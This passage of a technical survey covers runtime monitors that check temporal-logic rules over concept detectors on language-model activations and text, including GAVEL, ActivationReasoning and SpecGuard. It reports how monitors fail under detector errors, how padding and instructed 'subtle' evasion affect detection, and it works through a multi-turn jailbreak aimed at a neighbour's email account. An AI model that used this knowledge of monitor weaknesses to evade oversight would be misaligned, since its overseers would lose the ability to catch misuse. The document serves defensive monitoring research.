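Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister's *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (2021) defines two ways a property can withstand a distortion of the trace. A property is *immune* if the distortion never changes the verdict. A verdict is *trustworthy* if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the distorted trace, it is also correct for the original trace. A property that is not immune can still have one trustworthy verdict.

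Here is how five of the chatbot's rules fare. "None" means that the monitor can't trust any "true" or "false" it reaches.

| Rule | Repetition | Reordering | Loss | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬pay | immune | immune | "false" is trustworthy | none |
| F help | immune | immune | "true" is trustworthy | none |
| ¬pay W disclose | immune | none | none | none |
| G(danger → help within 50 tokens) | none | none | none | none |
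| G(danger → F help) | immune | immune | immune | immune |

Skipping tokens can hide a payment request but can't create one, so an alarm on G ¬pay remains valid however many tokens the probe skips. An alarm on the disclosure rule can be false, because the probe may skip the token with the disclosure, and the next payment request then looks like a violation. The rule with the deadline is the most fragile, since even a repeated token can push an offer of help from the 50th place after the danger to the 51st.

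G(danger → F help) is immune to every kind of distortion because its verdict is "undecided" after every prefix. Ferguson and colleagues prove that a formula is immune to corruption only if its verdict is the same after every prefix. The proof uses a result of Kauffman and colleagues, that immunity to one distortion implies immunity to any number of distortions of the same kind. Suppose a formula is immune to corruption and the verdict is "true" after some prefix of 10 steps. Enough corruptions can turn that prefix into any other prefix of 10 steps, so the verdict must be "true" after all of them. Every infinite trace begins with one of these prefixes, so every infinite trace satisfies the formula, and the verdict is "true" after every prefix of any length. The same reasoning applies to "false".

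So a company can't choose a useful rule that detector errors leave unaffected. It has to change what the monitor checks.

### Requiring more than one detection

Let A be the statement the company cares about, for example F pay, "the model asks for payment at some point". Ferguson and colleagues call a formula B a *surrogate* for A if A is true of the original trace whenever B is true of the received one. A monitor can then check B instead of A.

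Surrogates are easy to find, but most are useless. The formula "false" is a surrogate for everything because it never holds, so it never gives a wrong result. Adding a condition to a surrogate always produces another surrogate that catches fewer cases. The best choice is therefore the weakest surrogate, the one that is true as often as the guarantee allows. In general, the weakest surrogate for A is "every trace that could have led to this one satisfies A", which restates the problem. For statements that count occurrences, the framework yields an ordinary LTL formula instead.

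Suppose the distortion corrupts at most l steps in the whole trace. If the model never asks for payment, every payment detection occurs at a corrupted step, so there are at most l detections. Therefore, l + 1 detections prove at least one real request. No weaker condition is enough, because l detections could all be errors.

With l = 2, the monitor waits for three detections. The formula for this is

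F(pay ∧ X F(pay ∧ X F pay))

and in practice the monitor needs only a counter that stops at 3. The errors can fall anywhere, even at the worst possible steps, and the proof still holds.

The protection has a price, since errors can also hide real requests. Here a "payment step" is one at which the model really is asking for payment:

| Payment steps | Detections, with at most 2 corrupted steps | Alarm at 3 detections |
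|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | never |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | depends on the errors |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | depends on the errors |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | depends on the errors |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | depends on the errors |
| 5 | 3 to 7 | always |

In general, the tolerant monitor is certain to raise an alarm only after 2l + 1 payment steps. The head injury reply, with one sentence per step, has only one. If every detector works perfectly, the monitor counts one detection and never raises an alarm, so the company misses the violation because the monitor allows for errors that didn't happen.

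With one token per step, a single request that sets off the detector on three tokens in a row is enough to raise the alarm. The alarm comes two tokens after the first detection, which is 0.02 seconds for a model that writes 100 tokens a second, but by then a user who sees each token immediately has read most of the request.

The absence of an alarm proves less than an alarm does. If the pay detector never fires during a finished reply and l is 2, the monitor can establish that there were at most two payment steps, but not that there were none.

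Ferguson and colleagues work out surrogates only for counting, and leave the general method to a later paper. Similar reasoning gives surrogates for some rules about order. Suppose the rule is that the model must not ask for payment after danger, and l is 2. Three danger detections followed by three payment detections then prove a violation, because two errors can't account for all three detections of either kind, so a real danger came before a real request. This isn't the weakest surrogate, because a danger detection followed by a payment detection, three times in a row, would also prove a violation.

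Two channels with different faults can sometimes correct each other. For example, one log may have a single pair of neighbouring steps swapped, while another is in the right order but may have one wrong step. Both logs show disclose, then danger, then pay, with only one proposition true at each step. Ferguson and colleagues prove that the first two steps are then certain. A swap among the three steps would mean that the second log had two wrong steps, but it can have at most one. The third step remains doubtful because it may have been swapped with a fourth in the first log. The theorem doesn't cover two probes for the same concept, since both have the same kind of fault, which is to corrupt steps.

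### Treating an uncertain score as unknown

A single threshold discards information about how close a score was to the threshold. With two thresholds, the software could label a concept absent below 0.2, present above 0.8 and unknown in between. It could also label every concept unknown at a token that the probe skipped.

An ordinary LTL monitor can't represent "unknown", because it treats a missing proposition as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, replace each proposition with two, such as "pay is known to be true" and "pay is known to be false". If neither is in the trace at a step, the value is unknown. Their example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and sometimes can't distinguish a cut from a rust stain. They prove that when their monitor returns "true" or "false", a monitor with perfect information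 would return the same verdict. Their monitor has other verdicts too, including one for a formula that missing information has made permanently undecidable.

This method misses some verdicts that logic alone could settle. For example, "help or not help" is always true, but the method turns it into "help is known to be true or help is known to be false", which does not hold at a step where help is unknown.

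To keep such verdicts, the monitor can consider every *compatible trace*, meaning every way of filling in the unknown values. If all of them violate the rule, the verdict is "false". Take the rule against payment after danger, G(pay → ¬once danger). Its monitor has three states: "no danger yet", "danger seen" and "violated". Suppose the detectors report the following:

| Step | danger | pay | States the monitor could be in | Verdict |
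|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unknown | no | no danger yet, danger seen | undecided |
| 2 | yes | unknown | danger seen, violated | undecided |
| 3 | no | yes | violated | false |

The two unknown values allow four compatible traces. The model breaks the rule in all four, first at step 2 in two of them and first at step 3 in the other two. The alarm is therefore justified, although the monitor can't determine when the violation happened.

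If the danger detector had reported "no" at step 2, the monitor would have no verdict after step 3. The state would be either "no danger yet" or "violated", depending on the unknown value at step 1. The rule would stay undecided until danger was detected and a payment request came at the same step or later.

The number of compatible traces doubles with each unknown value, but the monitor only needs to store the set of possible states, and three states have just seven non-empty subsets. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, build monitors this way for ordinary software. One of their rules forbids a program from updating a collection and then continuing to read it with an old iterator. If the monitor loses two events and then sees an update followed by a read, all four ways of filling the gap break the rule,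 so the monitor reports a violation. They prove that their monitor never raises a false alarm and that no other monitor with this guarantee catches more violations. The set construction can become too large for properties with many states, so they also offer smaller monitors that catch fewer violations.

Numbers need more care because the same unknown value can enter a calculation twice. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, give the example of a processor whose last three load readings must total at most 15. The first reading is unknown but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor updates its total by adding each new reading and subtracting the one that drops out. If it stores only ranges, the final total lies between 12 and 20, so it can't tell whether the limit was exceeded.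 If it stores the unknown reading as x, the x cancels and the total is x + 4 + 5 + 7 − x = 16, which definitely exceeds the limit.

A count of threat detections over the last 100 tokens has the same structure. One unknown score would leave the count uncertain forever if the monitor represented unknown values as ranges, but if it uses symbols, the uncertainty disappears when the token with that score leaves the window. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a monitor can draw every valid conclusion in constant memory when the rules use only yes/no values, and they show that this is impossible in general when the rules also involve arithmetic.

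### Recovering verdicts with assumptions

Assumptions about the system, such as the length limit on replies, can also rule out compatible traces and so settle whether a rule holds when unknown values had left that undecided. Bollig gives a simple case in which the monitor can't observe an error directly. The monitor can infer the error from a signal that the system always shows after an error and never otherwise, but if the system looks the same with and without the error, more observation doesn't help.

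The health chatbot could have a signal of this kind if its software opened a payment form after every request for payment and at no other time. When the form opened, the monitor could conclude that the model had asked for payment, even if the pay detector had missed it.

Assumptions can also concern how fast values change. Kallwies and colleagues tested their monitor on emissions data from two car trips. With 20% of the readings off by up to 7%, it reached the correct verdict for both trips. When some readings were missing and it had no assumptions, it reached no verdict. Once they added the assumption that values such as speed and altitude change little from one moment to the next, it reached the correct verdict with up to 4% of the readings missing.

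A comparable assumption for text might be that a payment request always lasts at least three tokens. An unknown value between two confident absences would then have to be an absence too. This could resolve many isolated unknown values, but if a payment request can be as short as one token, the monitor will mark a real request as absent.

A statistical model can replace such assumptions, but it gives a probability of violation instead of a proof. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes filling gaps in a trace with a model learned from complete traces.

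### What the proofs assume about errors

Each method needs some guarantee about the errors. Counting detections requires a limit l on the number of corrupted steps. The method that uses compatible traces requires the real trace to be one of them, so every label the detector commits to must be correct. The monitor of Kushwaha and colleagues is given a description of which events can disappear and what remains in their place.

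Skipped tokens come close to meeting these conditions. The software can record exactly which positions the probe missed and mark all four propositions there as unknown. If the other labels are correct, the proofs about compatible traces then apply without estimating how often the probe falls behind.

Trained detectors don't meet that last condition. Training a probe doesn't limit how often it will be wrong in a new conversation, and its test accuracy is only an average over the test set. A score near 0 or 1 doesn't guarantee a correct label either. For example, the pay detector might give "I will never ask for your card number" a score of 0.97, and the monitor would treat the wrong label as correct.

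A measured error rate could suggest a value for l, but only with further assumptions. Suppose a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each token, independently of the others. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, it makes at most two errors about 92% of the time. For the limit to hold in 99.9% of replies of this length, l has to be 5, and longer replies need a larger l. With l = 5, the monitor needs six detections to raise an alarm and is certain to raise one only after 11 payment steps.

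The detector's errors are also probably not independent, because neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence. If the detector misreads the promise about the card number, it may fire on "ask", "card" and "number", and three errors are enough to break the rule for l = 2. If each step were a sentence instead of a token, these errors would count as one corruption. But the monitor would then need detections in three separate sentences to raise an alarm, and the chatbot that asked for $20 did so in a single sentence.

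## Experiments with logical rules over activations

GAVEL, by Rozenfeld and colleagues, is the best-developed system that checks logical rules over activations. Its rules are simpler than the temporal formulas in the proofs.

### How GAVEL gets its propositions

Rozenfeld and colleagues call their concepts "cognitive elements" and define 23 of them:

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Directives to the user | buy, click, download, go somewhere, grant access, provide information, send |
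| Tasks | create content, build trust, write an SQL query |
| Behaviours | engage emotionally, threaten, spread hate speech, pose as human, flatter and agree, endorse conspiracies |
| Topics | taxation, incorrect SQL, electoral politics, personal information, payment tools, LGBTQ+, ethnic or racial identity |

SQL, a language for querying databases, is on the list because one of the rules concerns SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through ordinary input fields.

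For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote short example texts, such as threatening sentences for "threaten", and training used 300 samples per element. The researchers told the model to think about the element, for instance making threats, while revising the text, and recorded activations at the tokens it wrote. Detectors trained this way were more accurate than detectors trained on the plain texts or on revisions where the instruction didn't name the element.

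The activations come from the attention part of each layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the researchers joined the attention outputs of layers 13 to 26, which gives about 57,000 numbers per token. With attention outputs, the system caught 95.5% of misuse conversations on average, compared with 82.3% when it used activations from the other main part of each layer. For conversations about racism, the share caught was 100%, compared with 31%.

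The detector is a small recurrent network with three layers of 256 units. Unlike a linear probe, a recurrent network carries a summary of earlier tokens forward, so its output at one token can depend on the tokens before it. The detector processes tokens in groups of five and gives each of the 23 elements its own probability, which a threshold turns into true or false. If the software waits for each group to fill, a label can arrive up to four tokens late.

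### The window and the rules

At each token, GAVEL looks back over the last N tokens and lists the elements that have appeared in any of them. A rule is a Boolean formula over this list, and it fires as soon as the formula is true. The language allows "and", "or" and "not", but none of the nine rules in the experiments uses "not":

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | create content ∧ (click ∨ provide information ∨ personal information) |
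| SQL injection | write an SQL query ∧ incorrect SQL |
| Delusion | endorse conspiracies ∧ (engage emotionally ∨ pose as human ∨ flatter and agree) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content ∧ LGBTQ+ ∧ (threaten ∨ spread hate speech) |
| Racism | create content ∧ ethnic or racial identity ∧ (threaten ∨ spread hate speech) |
| Elections | create content ∧ electoral politics |
| Tax scam | threaten ∧ taxation |
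| Romance scam | engage emotionally ∧ (any directive ∨ payment tools) ∧ (build trust ∨ pose as human) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information ∧ payment tools ∧ any directive |

Suppose a user asks the model for an email to the customers of a bank. With one sentence per step and a window that covers the whole conversation, the phishing rule works like this:

| Step | The model writes | Elements at this step | Elements so far | Rule |
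|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure, I can draft that. | none | none | false |
| 2 | Dear customer, your account is locked. | create content | create content | false |
| 3 | Click the link below to unlock it. | create content, click | create content, click | true |
| 4 | Have your card number ready. | create content, personal information | create content, click, personal information | true |

The rule fires at step 3. It would also fire on a shop's newsletter that invites readers to click through to a spring sale, because no element of the rule stands for deception. The elections rule is broader still, and a neutral summary of two candidates' programmes would satisfy it. A company whose policy is to stay out of politics altogether may want a rule that broad.

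When a rule fires, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared response, or steer it by changing its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether rules fire when they should. They also give each rule a readable version, but the one for phishing mistakenly uses "grant" where the formula uses "provide information". These are separate elements, so a reviewer who trusted the readable version would be wrong about what the monitor checks.

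### GAVEL's rules in temporal logic

"This element has appeared in the last N tokens" is a past-time "once" with a time limit. Write once[N] c for "c is true at this token or at one of the N − 1 tokens before it". The policy that the phishing rule enforces is then

G ¬(once[N] create ∧ (once[N] click ∨ once[N] provide ∨ once[N] personal))

This is a safety property, and its monitor needs one counter per element to track the number of tokens since that element was last detected. In the experiments, N usually covers the whole conversation, so the time limit has no effect and one bit per element is enough.

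With such a long window, the elements need not have anything to do with each other. If a user asks for a birthday poem and an hour later for help with a frozen browser, "create content" and "click" will both have appeared, and the phishing rule fires when the model writes "Click Restart". One remedy is to require both at the same token:

G ¬(create ∧ (click ∨ provide ∨ personal))

This still catches the phishing email at step 3, as long as the detector for "create content" stays on throughout the email. If the detector fires only on the opening words, a window of perhaps 100 tokens would be safer than either extreme.

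The order of the elements makes no difference either. Here are two conversations in which the same three elements appear:

| Step | Romance scam | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You have the kindest smile I've ever seen. (engage emotionally) | Send the signed form to the address on page 2. (send) |
| 2 | I lost my job last spring, so I know how you feel. (pose as human) | You tell such wonderful stories. (engage emotionally) |
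| 3 | Please send $300 so that I can visit you. (send) | I cried at my sister's wedding too. (pose as human) |

The rule for romance scams fires at step 3 in both. The companion chatbot arguably shouldn't claim to have a sister, but it isn't running a scam. What makes the first conversation a scam is that the request follows the courtship, and a past-time formula can express this:

G((directive ∨ payment tools) → ¬(once engage ∧ once (trust ∨ human)))

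Here "directive" stands for any of the seven directives. The formula fails at step 3 of the scam and never fails in the other conversation.

The temporal rule needs no new detector and hardly any new code, since GAVEL already stores whether each element has appeared. It differs from GAVEL's rule only in requiring the directive or payment tool to be present now, instead of at some point so far. Whenever the temporal rule raises an alarm, GAVEL's rule is true too, so on the same detector outputs the temporal rule can only remove alarms. Some of the removed alarms would be correct, for example if a scammer asks for money in the first message, adds the flattery afterwards and never repeats the request.

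### What "not" does over time

Rules with negation can still capture some information about order, because GAVEL evaluates each rule at every token. For example, the health chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before asking for payment. The rule "pay ∧ ¬disclose" fires if a payment request has appeared and a disclosure has not. If the window covers the whole conversation, the rule fires exactly when the chatbot asks for payment without first disclosing that it is an AI.

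A rule with "not" can also become false again after it has fired. If the chatbot asks for payment and discloses afterwards, "pay ∧ ¬disclose" is true only between the request and the disclosure, so a monitor that checked the list only at the end would miss the violation.

A shorter window causes the opposite error. In the reply about the head injury, the disclosure comes at step 2 and the payment request at step 7. A five-sentence window contains only steps 3 to 7 when the request arrives. It no longer includes the disclosure, so the rule raises a false alarm.

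The rule "danger ∧ ¬help" also cannot distinguish help that has not come yet from help that never comes. It fires at step 3 of that reply, one sentence before the chatbot offers to find an emergency room.

Even with negation, GAVEL's language can't express the rule against asking for payment after danger. Three short traces are enough to prove this:

| Trace | Breaks the rule? | Elements so far, at each step |
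|---|---|---|
| danger, then pay | yes | {danger}, then {danger, pay} |
| danger, then nothing | no | {danger}, then {danger} |
| pay, then danger | no | {pay}, then {danger, pay} |

A correct formula would have to fire on the first trace, and so be true for {danger} or for {danger, pay}. If it is true for {danger}, it also fires on the second trace. If it is true for {danger, pay}, it also fires on the third. A shorter window doesn't help. A one-step window gives {pay} at the second step of the first trace and at the first step of the third, and any other shorter window leaves these lists unchanged.

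### How well GAVEL detects misuse

For each of the nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 generated 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics, and GPT-5 checked them. Each conversation has 7 to 18 exchanges. For racism, the harmless conversations contain questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. The researchers used 50 misuse conversations per category to set the detector's thresholds and kept the rest for testing.

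On the slides for their conference talk, Rozenfeld and colleagues give these averages for Mistral-7B:

| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms on related harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% |
| One classifier for the nine kinds of misuse, on activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

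Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse conversations that set off an alarm and the share of harmless ones that don't. AUROC needs a score instead of a yes or no, so for a rule that joins several elements with "and", GAVEL takes the geometric mean of their probabilities. One missing element is enough to lower this score. If two elements have a probability of 0.9 and the third only 0.05, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05)^(1/3), or about 0.34.

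The second row matters most for the argument that rules beat a single classifier, because its classifier reads the same kind of activations as the rules. Most of its false alarms come from two categories, with 35% for phishing and 12% for elections. But the classifier was trained on 9,000 misuse dialogues and no harmless ones, so it had little chance to learn what harmless talk about phishing looks like. A classifier trained on both kinds of dialogue might do better.

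The ranking reverses on ordinary conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran GAVEL on 1,000 conversations from two public collections. It raised a false alarm on 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, compared with 3% and 0% for the single classifier. UltraChat consists largely of requests for information and written text, so "create content" and a directive may often appear in the same conversation for unrelated reasons, as with the poem and the frozen browser. Counting each rule's false alarms with a long window and a short one would test this explanation.

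The figures for individual categories are also less stable than one would expect from the averages. For e-commerce scams, the false alarm rate is 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the comparison of attention outputs with other activations.

### Distraction, evasion and other languages

When GPT-4 read the same conversations as text, with a description of what to look for, it and GAVEL each caught about 94% of the misuse on average. The researchers then padded the harmful output with a lot of harmless chatter, assuming an attacker could strip it out later. GPT-4's average fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%.

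The form of GAVEL's rules explains part of this robustness. If a rule contains no "not" and is evaluated over the whole conversation, it stays true once it becomes true, so padding can't undo an alarm as long as the detectors still recognise the harmful tokens. But each added token gives a detector another chance to misfire. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may be harder to distract.

In another test, the model had instructions to avoid detection, for example by using subtle language. GAVEL caught 95% on average and GPT-4 caught 84%. The gap was larger for medical advice that covertly promoted a service, where GAVEL caught 73% and GPT-4 24%, but GPT-4 did better on tax scams, with 91% against 71%.

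The training texts were all in English, but GAVEL still caught between 86% and 98% of the misuse in four categories tested in Spanish and Mandarin, with at most 2% false alarms. To use GAVEL on another model, a company can keep the texts and rules but has to record that model's activations and train a new detector.

### The cost of running it

On one graphics card, Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL's classification added 0.21 milliseconds, less than 1%. The detector needs about 150 MB of memory.

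Replacing the Boolean rules with temporal ones would barely change the running time. The monitor with 30 past-time formulas takes 0.8 microseconds per step on a laptop, which would add less than 1% to the 210 microseconds the detector takes to compute the propositions.

### What a test on generated dialogues can show

The results show that concepts learned one at a time can be combined to tell misuse from harmless talk about the same subject, and they allow a fair comparison of methods on the same conversations. They are much weaker evidence of how often GAVEL would be right in use, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the detectors' training texts and the test conversations. If GPT-4.1 has a typical way of writing a threat, the detectors may have learned to recognize that. The researchers also recommend writing rules by first describing a concrete misuse and then choosing elements to cover it, so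 a rule and its test conversations can easily be based on the same idea of, say, a tax scam.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on samples from three existing safety benchmarks, using a tool built on language models to write the elements, rules and training texts. The resulting monitors caught 76% of the phishing examples and between 91% and 98% in the other three categories. These figures cover only harmful examples, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the automatically written rules would flag.

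Mistral-7B didn't write the test conversations either, so its activations on them come from reading GPT-4.1's text. A monitor in use would mostly deal with text that the model is generating itself.

The test also counts a conversation as caught even if the rule fires after the victim has handed over the card number. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) criticises response-level scores such as AUROC for this reason, and separates three tasks: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure that is under way, and warning before it begins. GAVEL's scores cover only the first. They also don't show whether order matters, because the harmless conversations share a topic with the misuse but were not designed to contain the same elements in a different order.

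### ActivationReasoning: rules that derive new propositions

A GAVEL rule produces an alarm. In the system of Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, a rule produces a new proposition, which other rules can then use. Their example is

Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge

which lets the system recognise the Golden Gate Bridge without a detector for it. The program applies its rules again and again until nothing new follows, a procedure known as forward chaining.

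The basic propositions come from SAE features instead of trained probes. To find features for a concept, the researchers compare tokens with and without the concept and look for the features whose average values differ most. A single feature, a weighted sum of several, or a small decision tree over features can represent a concept. The tree can include exceptions, for example by defining hate speech as slurs or demeaning stereotypes outside an educational context.

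Each concept has a threshold, and the system applies it in two ways. Local evidence compares the score at each token with the threshold. Global evidence compares the average score over the whole text. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the text has four tokens:

| Scores at the four tokens | Local evidence | Global evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1.2, 0 | present at token 3 | absent (average 0.3) |
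| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | present at every token | present (average 0.6) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 1.0, 0.4 | present at token 3 | present (average 0.55) |

Local evidence suits concepts tied to a word, such as "bridge", and global evidence suits concepts spread over a passage, such as sarcasm. Only local evidence gives a temporal monitor an ordinary trace. With global evidence, a running average can rise above the threshold and fall below it again as the text grows. Ordinary code would have to compute that average outside the logic, as with the rate of threat detections.

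Helff and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two fairly small open models. In PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, one puzzle states that Alex is a lempus and asks whether Alex is not fast. The solution chains five rules: every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. Once the program has the answer, it steers the model by adding a vector for "true" or "false" to the activations.

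| Task | Llama alone | Llama with rules | Gemma alone | Gemma with rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 step | 51% | 95% | 49% | 94% | 97% |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | 50% | 95% | 48% | 94% | 66% |
| Flags, colours named | 41% | 75% | 35% | 94% | 83% |
| Flags, colours described | 30% | 63% | 26% | 86% | 69% |
| ProverQA, hard | 37% | 71% | 26% | 70% | 46% |

Accuracy on PrOntoQA doesn't fall with longer chains because a program does the reasoning, and a program that applies rules correctly makes no more mistakes in five steps than in one. The program also gets the puzzle's facts and rules in symbolic form, while the other models get them as text. The activations only have to supply the concepts in the question. The instruction-tuned version of Llama still scored near 50% when given the same symbolic rules as text, so the format alone doesn't explain the gap. The result shows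 that SAE features can identify the concepts in one short question more than 90% of the time, but it doesn't show whether they can track concepts through a long conversation.

### Flags, similes and the order of colours

The flag task comes closer to temporal logic. The model reads about a train whose cars have the colours of a country's flag and must name the country. Helff and colleagues print the rule for France as blue ∧ white ∧ red and the one for the Netherlands as red ∧ white ∧ blue. In propositional logic these are the same condition, so every such train would count as both French and Dutch. With the rules, Gemma named France correctly in 100% of cases and the Netherlands in 95%, so the program must use the order of the colours in some way that the printed rules leave out. Past-time formulas would state it openly:

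- France: red ∧ once (white ∧ once blue)
- Netherlands: blue ∧ once (white ∧ once red)

In the harder version of the task, the text replaces some colour names with comparisons, such as "painted like a tomato" for red. A plain SAE feature for the colour missed all of these comparisons. The multi-feature concepts recognised over 90% of them on both models, although they had learned from texts that name the colours directly. But the errors were concentrated in particular phrases. On Gemma, the system recognised yellow in every case of "like a lemon" but in only 12% of cases of "like a banana". A rule that depended on the second phrase would therefore fail most of the time, despite the high average.

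In their safety experiment, Helff and colleagues used BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harmful content. Balanced accuracy rose from 58% for the plain SAE to 73% with one feature per concept, 79% with several features per concept and 83% with decision trees. The rules contributed little, because each one only labels a category, such as terrorism, as unsafe. The gain came from better detectors, which suggests that a monitor's designer should improve the detectors first.

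Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. On one-step PrOntoQA with Gemma, keeping the two strongest features at each token gave 94% accuracy, but keeping three gave 66%. Helff and colleagues describe performance as stable across a broad range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with this drop.

Running the system raised the time per example from 0.11 to 0.37 seconds, though the researchers had not yet fully optimised the code. Part of the added time comes from the SAE, which for Llama has about 262,000 features with 4,096 weights each, and so performs about a billion multiplications per token. The system has to compute every feature to find the strongest, whereas a monitor that needs only four features could compute just those.

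### No full temporal monitor over activations yet

As of early December 2026, no published system seems to evaluate full temporal formulas, with operators such as "since" or "until", token by token over concept detectors on a model's activations. Several systems have either the temporal formulas or the detectors, but not both.

Some work uses temporal logic but not concept detectors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models. *SoK* (2026), another survey, describes TemporalGuard, which checks past-time formulas over the messages of a conversation. The monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) rewrites a formula after each step, using a labelling function that supplies the true propositions. A set of concept detectors could serve as that function, but the paper doesn't use one. *Confidence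 over Time* (2026) applies temporal logic to a model's confidence during its reasoning.

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal formulas and a model checker to label a set of robot plans, then trains a classifier on the results. The classifier reads an embedding (a vector that summarises a text) of the whole plan and a written explanation of it. This differs from monitoring activations with temporal logic, because the classifier doesn't follow the activations of the model that writes the plan, and no formula is checked after training.

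Other systems read a model's activations but don't check logical rules over them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) scores each token for signs that a model is gaming its task, and plots the scores as the model reasons. The scores fall early in Llama models and rise late in Qwen models, so their timing carries information. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) learns which concepts tend to follow which others in a small model's activations, which might help someone find candidate rules.

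Little software is missing, because GAVEL already labels every element as the text unfolds. The larger gap is the lack of evidence that these labels are correct at each point in the text. For "once", a single correct detection anywhere in a passage is enough, so GAVEL can score well even if its detectors fire late or flicker. Other operators are more sensitive to such errors. For example, the bit "owed", which records that the chatbot still has to offer help, goes back to false after a single mistaken detection of help.

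Flicker may be a particular problem for raw SAE features. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports that the most active feature changed at 58 of every 100 tokens in a sample from the open model GPT-OSS-20B. A feature can stay active after another overtakes it, so a proposition based on a single feature may flicker less than this. But a formula that requires a concept to hold without a break, such as "threat until apology", would need a steadier signal, or smoothing before the threshold is applied.

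A proper test would also need different conversations, with each violation paired with a harmless conversation that contains the same concepts in another order. Annotators would have to mark the tokens where each concept begins and ends. Researchers could then compare the two versions of the romance rule by counting how many false alarms the temporal version removes and how many scams it misses.

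## Experiments with temporal logic monitors that read text and actions

Several research groups have built monitors that check temporal formulas against the behaviour of language models. These monitors take their propositions from the text of a conversation, or from an agent's calls to outside tools such as a refund system, and do not use activations. The results are still relevant to activation monitors, which would use the same formulas and checking algorithms.

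### SpecGuard: attacks spread over several turns

A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model into giving help that its developer has forbidden. A patient attacker can spread the attempt over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, treat such attacks as patterns in a trace. Each step of the trace is one turn, meaning a user's message together with the model's reply, and 15 propositions describe it:

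| About | Propositions |
|---|---|
| The user's message | harmful objective, request for steps, evasion tactic, continuation, rising intent, reference to an earlier objective |
| The model's reply | substantive content, procedural detail, specific method, enabling action, targeted content, partial help, effective refusal |
| The history | active harmful context, objective from an earlier turn |

SpecGuard uses 52 handwritten text matchers rather than a neural network. They look for things like numbered steps, quantities with units and refusal phrases in English or Chinese. Six more matchers connect the findings, for example by linking a request to continue with an objective from an earlier turn. Fixed rules then turn the findings into propositions.

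Li and colleagues exclude any proposition that already states the verdict, such as "the reply is harmful". A formula using such a proposition would only repeat an earlier classifier's output. But the finding "harmful action details delivered" is enough by itself to make "procedural detail" true, so much of the judgement about harm is still made before any formula is evaluated.

The ten formulas describe forbidden patterns in LTLf, and the monitor raises an alarm when one becomes true. Four of them have the form F B, where B describes a single turn. The other six have the form F(H ∧ X G), where H describes one turn and G the next. One of these is

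F(harmful objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ detailed help))

A reply counts as "detailed help" if it has substantive content, is not an effective refusal, and contains at least one of procedural detail, a specific method, an enabling action or targeted content. Once the pattern is complete, no later turn can undo it, so the alarm is justified even if the conversation continues.

The automaton for this formula has three states. It starts in "start", moves to "pending" after a turn with a harmful objective, and reaches "violation" if the very next turn completes the pattern:

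| Turn | The user writes | The model replies | True propositions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I want to get into my neighbour's email. | I can't help with that. | harmful objective, effective refusal | pending |
| 2 | Is email older than the web? | Yes, by about twenty years. | substantive content | start |
| 3 | I still want to get into that account. | No, that would be illegal. | harmful objective, effective refusal | pending |
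| 4 | Just continue with the first step. | (an explanation of how to begin) | continuation, substantive content, procedural detail | violation |

At turn 2 the automaton returns to "start" because the turn neither completes the pattern nor contains a new harmful objective. If at turn 3 the user had asked the model to continue and received the explanation, this formula would have missed it. SpecGuard covers longer gaps with the two history propositions, which the extraction program computes from earlier turns. A past-time operator such as "once" could express this dependence on earlier turns in the formula itself, where a reviewer could see it.

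In a live conversation, SpecGuard checks each reply before sending it. If a reply would complete a forbidden pattern, SpecGuard withholds it and keeps the automaton states from before that turn, so the conversation can continue from "pending" with a different reply. The check, including the text matchers, averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor with four processes running in parallel.

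### How much of SpecGuard's accuracy comes from order

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 recorded conversations and compared it with four guard models, which are language models trained to classify messages as harmful or harmless. Each cell gives the share of harmful conversations that the monitor caught, then the share of harmless ones on which it raised a false alarm:

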